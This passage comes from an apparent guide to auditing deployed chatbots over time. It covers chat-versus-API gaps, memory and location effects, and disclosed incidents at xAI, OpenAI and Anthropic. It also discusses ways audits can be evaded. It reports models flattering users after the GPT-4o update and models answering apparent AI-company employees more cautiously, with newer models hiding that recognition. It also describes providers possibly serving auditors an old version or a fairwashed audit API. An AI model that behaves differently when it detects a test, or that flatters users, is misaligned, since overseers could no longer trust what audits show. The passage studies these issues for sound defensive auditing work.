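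The sites cited in chat and API answers overlapped about half as much as those cited in two chat answers. In 61 per cent of the ChatGPT pairs and 43 per cent of the Gemini pairs, the chat and API answers had no site in common. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than its chat interface did, and technology magazines less often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube than its chat interface.

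The researchers tested the chatbots without logging in, and ChatGPT did not display which model was answering. When asked, it gave its name as GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they used in the API, but they could not verify this. This API setup was a poor guide to the chatbot's sources, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, the search system or something else was responsible.

Chat and API answers may differ less in content than in their sources. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put fifty patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times through chat and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, two answers from the same route shared about 65 per cent of the clinical concepts they added, such as diagnoses and tests, and answers from different routes shared about 62 per cent. Style differed much more, with chat answers averaging 377 words and API answers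 268. The API could therefore be a fair approximation for checking whether a model mentions the right tests, but not for studying how patients understand the advice.

### The gap changes between models and over time

Measuring the gap between chat and API answers once may not be enough to correct later API results. In the health study, several differences reversed from one model version to the next. GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue in 98 per cent of chat answers and 71 per cent of API answers, whereas GPT-5.4 did so in 67 per cent of chat and 99 per cent of API answers. Correcting the GPT-5.4 API result by the gap found for GPT-5.3 would have made the estimate less accurate.

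*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave a pseudo-scientific claim similar scores through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). Higher scores mean stronger endorsement of the claim. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the average web score had dropped to 5.5. Repeated audits of the API alone would have missed this drop. For other models, sometimes the API score was higher and sometimes the web score was.

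Klem and Peters found that social sycophancy, such as softening deserved criticism, was more common in chat than through the API for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but less common for DeepSeek. In moral conflicts, DeepSeek sided with both parties 82.3 per cent of the time through the API and 43.0 per cent in chat. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may play a part, but that seems unlikely because the same company built both versions.

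Their result for ChatGPT also conflicts with the Stanford one. Both teams tested GPT-5.3 on conflicts from the same collection. Klem and Peters found that it sided with both parties 24 points more often in chat than through the API. Wang and colleagues found that it did so 3 points less often in chat, which could be due to chance. The teams used different samples, and the accounts, dates and wording may also have differed. Until someone finds out which of these mattered, neither figure can be used as a general correction to API results for ChatGPT.

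The direction of other differences can't be safely assumed either. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in moderation between the API and the chat interface. Klem and Peters report that the chat versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were stricter, so an API audit like AI Watchman may understate how often ChatGPT users meet a refusal. Stricter chatbots may not be gentler, however. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models answered psychological questionnaires by both routes and scored lower on hostility through the API.

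### How to question a chat interface

The simplest method is to copy questions and answers by hand, as the Princeton assistants did. It needs no special software and closely resembles ordinary use, but it is too slow for a large panel that runs every week.

Auditors can instead use a program that operates a browser. Wang and colleagues' software opens a new chat, selects the model, enters the prompt and checks the page twice a second until two signs show that the answer is complete. It does not paste prompts, because one chatbot turned long pasted text into a file attachment. The program saves the whole page and extracts the answer later, so no answers are lost if a redesign breaks the extraction.

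Browser audits remain slow. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. At that rate, one pass through the 1,458 prompts takes more than a day. Wang and colleagues have published their software, as have Klem and Peters. Other auditors can build on this software, but they will have to repair it when a provider redesigns its site.

Some products run on models that outsiders can't query separately. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, serves speakers of some English dialects worse than others. Amazon had said that Rufus ran on a custom model, so earlier audits of models such as GPT offered little guidance. The researchers created a new Amazon account, typed their prompts into the mobile app by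 hand, and marked each answer for errors and expressions of uncertainty. According to Kirgis and colleagues, they also built an imitation of Rufus through OpenAI's API for comparison. Such an imitation can help show whether a problem is specific to the product, but it can't replace testing the product.

### What a clean test account leaves out

Even answers from the real app may not represent what its users receive. Auditors usually test it from a new account or without one, turn memory off, and ask one question per chat. This makes rounds of an audit comparable, but few regular users use the app this way.

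A chatbot with memory typically takes short notes from earlier conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant to a new question, and adds them to the text the model receives. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three popular memory systems, reports that they may increase sycophancy. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users. Memory profiles had the largest effect on agreement with the user, raising it by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context had nothing to do with the user. An audit that uses accounts with no history may therefore underestimate sycophancy toward the people who use a chatbot most.

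Location can also affect the answers. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions, using 12 locations and 13 languages, and found that moderation varied substantially by location. An auditor with a server in Virginia may miss a refusal that users in another country see regularly. Partly for this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their chat requests through home internet connections in the Netherlands, and their results apply to that setting.

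People on different subscriptions may get different models, as OpenAI's usage limits showed. The Stanford team used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which companies buy, so its ChatGPT results may not hold for people with free accounts. Some features also depend on who is asking and what they ask about. Pu and colleagues selected OpenAI's health mode for all 50 of their questions, but it activated for only 42, and the other eight concerned someone else's health. That mode can draw on a user's medical records, and outsiders can't reproduce it through the API.

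Providers also test changes on a fraction of their users. If a provider randomly assigns a share s of accounts to the new version, an auditor with k accounts will miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. For a test on 5 per cent of accounts, an auditor with three accounts has an 86 per cent chance of missing the change, and would need 59 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of having at least one in the test group. Asking more questions from the same account does not help. Conversely, if an auditor's only account is in the test group, the auditor will report a change that 95 per cent of users never saw. Mistral's staged move to a new interface, which Vasilyev noticed in his own account, raises the same problem.

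Finally, single questions leave out the rest of the conversation. In the health study, 76 per cent of GPT-5.3's chat answers asked the patient for more information. A single-turn audit stops before the patient would have replied, so it can miss both a later correction and a later dangerous mistake. In the Princeton tests, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help at similar overall rates in chat, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end.

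### Real users' accounts and donated conversations

Researchers can include these influences by asking real users to enter the prompts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants logged in to their own accounts, entered 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the APIs, without any history.

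On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, the users' answers were more varied. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93 per cent of API answers but only 35 per cent of users' answers. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent. More API queries would not have brought the estimate any closer. If p₀ is the rate through the API and p̄ the average rate among users, the expected squared error after n API answers is

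(p₀ − p̄)² + p₀(1 − p₀)/n

For Tesla, the first term is 0.336. The second term is already below 0.001 after 100 answers, and further queries reduce only that term.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the variety to personalisation, but personal history was not the only difference in their comparison. The users also used the chat interface, with its own system prompt and tools, from many different places. A third group of answers, from chat accounts with no history, would have separated the effect of the interface from that of the history. Answers from the users' accounts are still the better guide to what those users received, whatever the cause of the variety.

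The team also tried to imitate real users through the API. They placed earlier conversations from a public collection before the question, or gave the model a short description of the user. Answers with the added conversations varied less than the answers real users received. The descriptions usually produced the most variety, sometimes more than real users saw. Simulated users can show that an answer depends on personal context, but an auditor should check them against real accounts before using them to estimate a rate.

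A continuous audit could return to the same volunteers in every wave, so that lasting differences between people cancel out, as differences between questions do in a fixed panel. But repeated questions may end up in the chatbot's memory and influence later answers, and volunteers' histories keep growing. If answers change, the auditor has to work out whether the provider changed the system or the users changed their own context. Asking the same questions at the same time from a few clean accounts can help distinguish the two.

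Researchers can avoid test questions by using past chats that people donate. These contain the questions people asked, their follow-ups, and the answers they received. Donated chats are the most direct evidence of what happened to those people, but they are poorly suited to measuring change because donors ask different things each month. Donors may also differ from people who decline, or leave out their most private conversations.

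Donated and shared conversations can still improve a fixed panel. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their shopping questions from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of real conversations with language models. The people in them tend to be interested in technology, so the researchers used the collections for realistic wording, not to estimate how often consumers ask for shopping advice. Jain and Park added real conversation histories to controlled requests to compare the same model with and without context.

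### Which claims each route supports

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A model offered through an API has changed | Repeated API requests | Whether people using the app are affected |
| A developer's product may now behave differently | API requests with that product's prompts, tools and settings | How other products behave |
| The app gives a new user this answer | Clean browser sessions from several accounts | What users with memory or other subscriptions see |
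| Memory changes an answer | Otherwise identical accounts with and without memory | How many users are affected |
| A certain share of users receives this answer | Answers from a representative group of real accounts | Which part of the system causes it |
| Particular people received harmful answers | Their donated conversations | How common such answers are |

A result from one kind of access can support a claim about another if the auditor has checked the connection. For example, a newsroom could ask 200 election questions through the API every day and put a random 50 of them to the app every week. If the two series move together for months, the API results become better evidence about the app, though only for those questions and account types. The newsroom should keep testing the app even when the API looks stable, because a new system prompt for ChatGPT, like the one OpenAI introduced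 for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, need not affect the API. Even if the two series agree, the provider could be recognising test accounts and treating them differently.

Many audits should test the API because that is what the customer uses. A company that builds a customer-service program on an API never receives ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or filters, so tests of the ChatGPT app would mislead it. It should send test requests from its own region to the host its product uses, with the same model name, instructions, tools and length limit.

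## Can an outsider tell what caused a detected change?

An auditor who tests a product through the same route as its users can show that it has changed, but learns little about why from that alone. Good detectors react to almost any change. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, designed their border inputs to detect a change whatever its cause, from fine-tuning to a new compiler. The cause matters because the remedy depends on it. A customer can pin a snapshot if the provider has pointed an alias to a different model version, or switch hosts if one host has a fault.

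| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Answers to unrelated questions change and stay changed | Quantization or new serving software |
| Re-pointed alias | The alias changes but older snapshots do not | A filter that applies only to the alias |
| Edited system prompt | The app changes but the API does not | A new model used only in the app |
| New filter | Refusals rise on a few topics and other answers stay the same | Retraining on those topics |
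| Quantization | A host's answers move away from those of the published weights | New hardware |
| Routing | Some answers resemble another model's | A test on a fraction of users |
| Serving fault | Some requests go wrong, then recover suddenly | Temporary routing to a weaker model |
| New search results | The change disappears when search is off | New search software |
| Real events | Only topical questions change, at several providers | New safeguards on the same topics |
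| The auditor's own tools | A local control model appears to change too | A fault in a gateway that carries all the requests |

For some incidents, the provider later disclosed the cause, which makes it possible to check what an outsider could have worked out.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI blamed Grok's first incident, in February 2025, on a former OpenAI employee who had changed the system prompt to shield Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. But according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's answers remained softer after xAI removed the change. Either the prompt was only part of the cause, or something else had changed in the meantime.

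The cause was clearer in May. xAI said in a statement quoted by Neowin (2025) that an unauthorised edit was made to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a dog or a baseball player. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented this the same day, and xAI explained it on 16 May. Almost any panel sent to the bot on X that day would have caught the change, even one without political questions. Requests to the API would probably have missed it, because the edit was to the bot's own prompt.

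The July incident was shorter. According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update went live at about 11 pm on 7 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours. Users and xAI both noticed the problem on 8 July. A daily wave would have had a two in three chance of overlapping with the fault, and a weekly wave about a one in ten chance. The panel would also have needed questions posted as replies to other people's posts, including extremist ones, because the update changed how Grok interpreted those posts.

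Several explanations circulated that week. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that users linked a rightward shift in Grok to a visible prompt edit telling it to assume some media information was biased. Musk first called the bot too compliant with users. Days later, according to Maginative (2025), he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In its statement, xAI instead blamed an upstream code change that added outdated instructions.

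xAI found the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt to see when the behaviour stops. An outsider could not have done the same with the published prompts. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history. An auditor who relied on that history would have found a real edit and could easily have blamed the wrong one.

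Outsiders can use published system prompts to test whether a prompt change could have caused a shift in answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one such test, in which the newspaper sent 41 political questions to Grok's API with system prompts from different dates. By the 11 July version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A version for businesses, without these instructions, was much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts could produce the shift, but it doesn't rule out other changes to the live bot.

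### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old model that took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports widespread user complaints before the rollback.

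OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, but none of the tests it required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. An outside audit could have caught the change by asking questions in the chat interface every day that invited flattery or agreement with a bad plan. The update was fully deployed for only about three days before the rollback began, so a weekly audit would have had about a three in seven chance of running during that time.

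An outsider could have dated the change more easily than explained it. Training caused the problem, and the Sunday edit to the system prompt only counteracted it. Because the behaviour improved after that edit, an outsider might have concluded that an earlier prompt edit was the cause. A pinned GPT-4o snapshot in the API would have helped little, because the snapshot should have stayed the same under either explanation.

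OpenAI's own explanation is tentative. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In April 2024, an Anthropic employee responded to complaints about Claude 3 by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that he saw nowhere drift could happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later, three faults outside that file made Claude's answers worse.

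| Fault | When it began | What went wrong | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August 2025 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | Very few requests affected |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code had syntax errors | Not affected |
| Token selection | 25 August | Software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Not affected |

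The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix by 18 September.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load balancing change. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

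Comparing hosts would have been the most informative audit. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Of 1,000 requests sent to each service in the worst hour, about 160 would have gone to the wrong servers at Anthropic and at most two at Bedrock. That gap would have suggested that the cause was how Anthropic served the model rather than a change in its weights. For the corrupted output, counting Thai and Chinese characters in English answers would have been more sensitive than an accuracy score.

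The routing was also "sticky", so once a message had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. If an auditor put all the questions into one conversation, the fault might affect nearly all of them or none. With ten separate conversations, the chance of missing the faulty servers completely would be about 17 per cent at the 16 per cent rate and 92 per cent at the original 0.8 per cent rate.

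### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparable account of its programming tool, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes weeks of complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API.

| Dates | Change | A test that could have isolated it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | The same tasks at the default setting and with effort set to high |
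| 26 March to 10 April | After an hour's pause, the tool kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | The same task with and without a long pause |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Frequent coding tests through Claude Code |

Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product. The other two problems were harder to identify. Auditors who started a new session for every question would never have triggered the deletion bug. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal tests, but when Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop.

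An independent tracker was already running 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change had to be about 13.8 points to be statistically significant in one day's results, or 4.8 points over a week's 350 tasks. The length limit lasted only four days, or about 200 tasks, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3-point drop.

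The same sample size makes short faults hard to confirm. In a Hacker News discussion of such daily tests, a member of the Claude Code team disclosed that the software around the model had been faulty from 26 to 28 January. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, because overloaded servers and other chance effects can change the score. Another commenter replied that the test should measure declines caused by overload.

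A change in what the product displays can also look like a change in behaviour. When Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users, an auditor who measured visible reasoning would have recorded a fall to zero. Claude Code's lead developer Boris Cherny, writing as bcherny, said the change affected only the interface and not how much the model reasoned.

### Comparisons that narrow the causes

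An auditor can also ask an alias and a pinned snapshot the same questions before and after an alarm, then compare the results to see how much of the change is specific to the alias.

| Refusal rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Pinned snapshot | 11% | 13% | +2 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 7 points | +6 points |

The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

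(20 − 12) − (13 − 11) = 6 percentage points

If the alias and its comparison would otherwise have changed by the same amount, 6 of the 8 points are specific to the alias. The other 2 could come from a shared filter, the auditor's grader or chance. With 1,000 answers in each of the four groups, and treating the groups as independent, the 6-point estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 1.7 to 10.3. With 200 answers in each group, the interval would include zero.

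Earlier waves can test the assumption that the alias and the snapshot would have kept moving together, which is more plausible if the gap between them stayed near one point for months. The starting rates matter too. Suppose the alias's refusal rate still rose from 12 to 20 per cent, but the snapshot's rose from 2 to 4. If the shared cause adds 2 points everywhere, the alias should have reached only 14 per cent, 6 points below its actual rate. If the shared cause doubles refusals, the alias should have reached 24 per cent, 4 points above its actual rate. A control with a similar starting rate avoids most of this problem.

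The 6 points still do not prove that the provider switched the alias to a different snapshot, because a new filter might apply only to the alias. To look for a match, the auditor can send the same questions to every available snapshot. When OpenAI moved the name "GPT-4o" from its May snapshot to its August snapshot in October 2024, a two-sample test could have shown that the alias no longer matched the May snapshot but did match the August one.

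For an open-weight model, the auditor can query the same weights at several hosts. A change at only one host suggests a local cause, such as quantization, new hardware or a different system prompt. Simultaneous changes at all of them suggest a fault in a shared gateway or in the auditor's software. Several hosts may also have replaced an old model at about the same time.

Turning search off helps separate changes in the model from changes in the material it retrieves. If answers change only with search on, the web pages or the provider's search software may have changed. An auditor who saved the old pages can put them into a request with search off. If the model now gives its old answer, the change in pages is a likely cause. This test only approximates the search product, which may select and shorten pages differently.

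Timeless questions can serve as a control for topical ones, as in the election audit by Cen and colleagues. If a model without search changes only its answers to topical questions, this week's news cannot be the cause. The remaining explanations are new safeguards or the auditor's setup, and the local open-weight control model can help check the setup.

### Why several causes often remain

Some causes have exactly the same effect on a system's answers, so an auditor cannot tell them apart however many answers it collects. The formula for token probabilities divides each score by the temperature, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, which a provider could do by changing the weights of the model's last layer. In the customer-service example, either change raises the probability of an order lookup from 0.637 to 0.869.

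Other causes look the same in one test but can be told apart with a different one. Suppose 84 per cent of requests go to servers that answer a question correctly 75 per cent of the time, and the rest go to faulty servers that answer it correctly 25 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy is 67 per cent, the same as if every server's accuracy had fallen to 67 per cent. An auditor who sends each request separately cannot tell which has happened. If routing is sticky, meaning that all requests in a session go to the same server, the auditor can find out by asking several questions per session, because faulty servers will make the errors cluster in some sessions.

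Causes can also overlap, as they did in both of Anthropic's incidents. An auditor who looks for a single cause may reject the real ones because none of them explains the whole pattern. Even the provider may remain unsure. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection fault in Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there as a precaution.

Wang and colleagues compared chat and API answers, closely matching accounts, tools and timing, but they do not attribute the gap between the answers to any one mechanism. They sort possible causes into those they controlled, those they tested and those they could not observe. An auditor can sort the possible causes of a detected change in the same way.

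### What to do after an alarm

1. **Repeat the questions at once.** The first estimate is probably too high, because an alarm is more likely when chance exaggerates a change. The new answers should therefore provide the estimate of its size. If they look normal, the alarm may have been false or the fault may have ended, as Grok's did after 16 hours.

2. **Check the instruments.** The auditor should regrade stored answers, question the local control model and compare the exact requests from before and after. Returned model names and stop reasons can reveal a fallback. In *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations report that fallbacks and refusals kept them from fully evaluating that model.

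3. **Look across hosts and versions.** The alias, the pinned snapshot and other hosts should receive the same questions within the same hour. A comparison made a week later may miss a temporary fault.

4. **Read changelogs and status pages, and save copies.** Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned Anthropic's published prompts into a dated history that shows each edit. Other notices reveal only that something is wrong. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially listed three affected API services but gave no cause. Matching dates are weak evidence. If a provider publishes an entry every ten days on average, at random, a seven-day window has about a 50 per cent chance of containing one. The entry should also predict the kind of change the auditor found.

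5. **Run a wider panel.** Questions on other topics, in other languages and in longer conversations can show how far the change extends. The auditor should write down what each remaining cause predicts before looking at the results.

6. **Ask the provider.** Providers often decline to explain suspected changes, but a precise report is easier to investigate. It should include prompts, raw answers, times, regions and request identifiers, which may let engineers trace the servers involved. Anthropic credited specific, reproducible examples from users with helping it find the Claude Code faults.

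7. **Publish the finding with its uncertainty.** The auditor should report the size and date of the change separately from its cause, list the explanations that remain, and include the provider's reply. In the refusal example, the auditor could report a rise specific to the alias and name a new model and a new filter as possible causes. If a change may be harming people, the answers should come out before the explanation is complete. Toler documented Grok's behaviour two days before xAI named a cause.

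## Can providers block or mislead an audit, and what do the rules say?

An audit depends on the provider continuing to answer the auditor's requests, and its results apply to users only if the provider treats the auditor the same way it treats them. Providers can fail to meet either condition by accident, and outsiders often can't tell this from deliberate obstruction.

### Obstacles that may be accidental

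Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-token request to all 813 endpoints that OpenRouter listed, and 710 answered correctly. Many of the failures came from rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and free models had the most. These limits protect scarce computing power, so they are not a sign of obstruction. But if most failures happen at busy hours, the remaining answers mostly show how the system behaves when it is quiet. Bot detection, which websites use against spam and scraping, also slows audits of chat interfaces, as it did for the Stanford team.

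Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. Its own API still accepted them, and Chauvin and colleagues give no reason for the difference. Hourly logprob tracking with 16 tokens would cost at most about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14. A gap in the data is a bigger risk than the added cost, because a script that always requests one token will collect only error messages until someone notices. Switching to OpenAI's own API would avoid the limit, but the auditor would need a new reference sample for that endpoint.

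Providers also have a security reason to withhold logprobs. According to Chauvin and colleagues, researchers have used them to reconstruct prompts and extract proprietary details of a model, including part of its weights. When a provider replaces a model with one that returns no logprobs, such as GPT-6 Astra, the auditor loses the cheapest detection method, whatever the provider's motive.

### Treating auditors differently from users

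A provider could hide a change without blocking the audit by giving the auditor the old version and everyone else the new one. A fixed panel makes this easier because the auditor sends the same questions on a regular schedule, often from the same account. The requests can also be easy to recognize because few ordinary customers make them, such as an hourly request for the logprobs of one token after the letter "x".

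Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also store old logprobs and replay them. They expect that covering every likely prompt would take too much memory, and that auditors could get around a limited store with longer prompts. They also argue that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. But that deters a provider only if it thinks someone might catch it, which is unlikely when only one auditor is watching through one account.

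There is little evidence that companies have misled auditors. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues cite differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and similar inconsistencies at Meta. These cases concern social networks, not chatbots, and the differences could come from a faulty API rather than deliberate deception. Chauvin and colleagues describe evasion as a temptation for AI providers but report no cases of it. The lack of reported cases is only weakly reassuring, because an ordinary audit would not detect successful evasion.

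A model may also treat auditors differently even if its provider does nothing. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously, and that their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to spot.

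A constant effect of this kind would bias an audit's estimate of what users receive but would mostly cancel out when the auditor compares two waves. If a new version became better at recognising tests, however, the comparison would fail, and the auditor might record a safety improvement that users never experience.

### Comparing the audit API with a second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a company that gives a regulator a special API for audits. They call it "fairwashing" when the company uses that API to make a discriminatory system look fair. They measure fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of an advantaged one. A ratio of at least 0.8 counts as compliant.

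Suppose a hiring tool accepts 50 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.24. If the audit API also returns "accept" for about 32 per cent of the women whom the real tool rejects, women's acceptance rate appears to be 40 per cent and the ratio 0.8, so the tool looks compliant to the regulator. More queries to the same API cannot reveal the deception, because the API alters those answers in the same way.

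In the proposed defence, the Two-Source Audit Model, the auditor checks some of the API's answers against a source that is harder for the company to manipulate, such as the interface that ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. For example, the API may state each applicant's gender while the public form gives only a first name, so the auditor has to guess the gender from the name and will sometimes be wrong even if the company is honest.

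Let p be the share of cases in which the two sources match when the company is honest, and γ the share of checked answers that the company has altered. An honest company produces a mismatch with probability 1 − p. With manipulation, the probability becomes

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The first term covers altered answers that the comparison detects, and the second covers unaltered answers that fail to match by accident. The auditor counts the mismatches and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest company would plausibly produce. The table applies the formula to 127 checks with p = 94.2 per cent, the accuracy the researchers achieved when guessing gender from French first names. In this case, the auditor raises an alarm if there are more than 12 mismatches, which keeps the false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

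| Share of checked answers altered | Expected mismatches out of 127 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 | 3% |
| 5% | 13.0 | 54% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |
| 20% | 29.8 | Over 99% |

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the model in a simulation. They trained a simple program on a standard income dataset to predict who earned more than $50,000. It had a disparate impact ratio of 0.24, and the simulated company had to alter its answers at a rate of 32 per cent to appear fair. When the audit used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checking, it detected the alterations 70 per cent of the time. With about 340, it always detected them, but it had fewer queries left for measuring fairness. The 70 per cent is lower than the formula would suggest, perhaps partly because the company altered only the rejections of women, so the share of all answers it altered was well below 32 per cent.

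The method assumes that the company will not recognise the auditor in the public interface and manipulate that as well. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest making the auditor harder to identify, for instance by varying internet addresses and behaving like an ordinary user.

The auditor must also find out, independently of the company, how often the two sources naturally match. Otherwise, a company that altered 10 per cent of its answers could claim that they match only 85.4 per cent of the time when the true rate is 94.2, and all the extra mismatches would look like noise.

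This second assumption is hard to meet for chatbots. The app and the API can give different answers because they use different system prompts, tools or model versions, and the measured gap varies by model and date. Only the provider knows how much of the gap has a legitimate cause, so the auditor would have to trust the company it is auditing. A sudden change in a gap that had been stable for months would still justify an investigation, although a new system prompt in the app could also cause it.

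For an audit of an API, a better second source is the same API reached through other customers' accounts. With those customers' permission, the auditor could send identical requests, including the same system prompts and tools, from the audit account and from theirs at the same moment, then compare the two batches of responses with a two-sample test. A significant difference would not prove deception, because region, staged updates and account-specific safeguards could still differ, but it would have far fewer innocent explanations than a difference between the API and the app.

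### Hidden questions and several auditors

An auditor can publish some of the panel's questions so that others can check the method, and keep the rest private because a provider cannot prepare for questions it has never seen. If scores improve on the public questions but not on the private ones, the provider may have tuned the system to the public set. With 200 questions of each kind, each asked five times per wave, the difference between the change in the public score and the change in the private score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, under the assumptions used earlier for a fixed panel (w = 0.10, d = 0). The auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 5.6 points.

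Private questions lose some of their value once they are in the provider's logs, but auditors can limit this loss by replacing some of them in every wave. The new questions should resemble ordinary requests, because otherwise the provider or the model may detect that they are a test.

Several auditors with different questions, accounts and schedules are harder to evade than one. If a provider had an 80 per cent chance of recognising each of four auditors independently, it would recognise all four only 41 per cent of the time. That figure would be higher if the auditors shared a gateway or copied each other's published questions. Separate teams also guard against honest mistakes, since a fault in one team's software is unlikely to appear in the others' results.

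Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model without it detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing a random sample of real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors can combine the two approaches, reviewing real interactions to see what users receive and writing questions to test situations that have not yet arisen.

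### Terms that restrict testing

A provider can also stop an audit by closing the auditor's account, and its terms may give it a reason to do so. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read to do so. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking.

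For those five companies, the finding is an interpretation of the contracts. A university that publishes refusal rates is not obviously building a competing product, and Abraham and Bucknall cite no case of a provider using such a clause against an academic auditor. They do cite a dispute between competitors, in which Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under its clause on competing products. According to press reports, Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking.

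Even an unclear clause can discourage an auditor who would lose months of continuous measurements if the provider closed the account. Using another host may not solve the problem, because hosts have their own terms. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". Openness in other areas doesn't guarantee permission to test either. Cohere had the highest percentage score on Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scorecard, counting only the questions that applied to each company.

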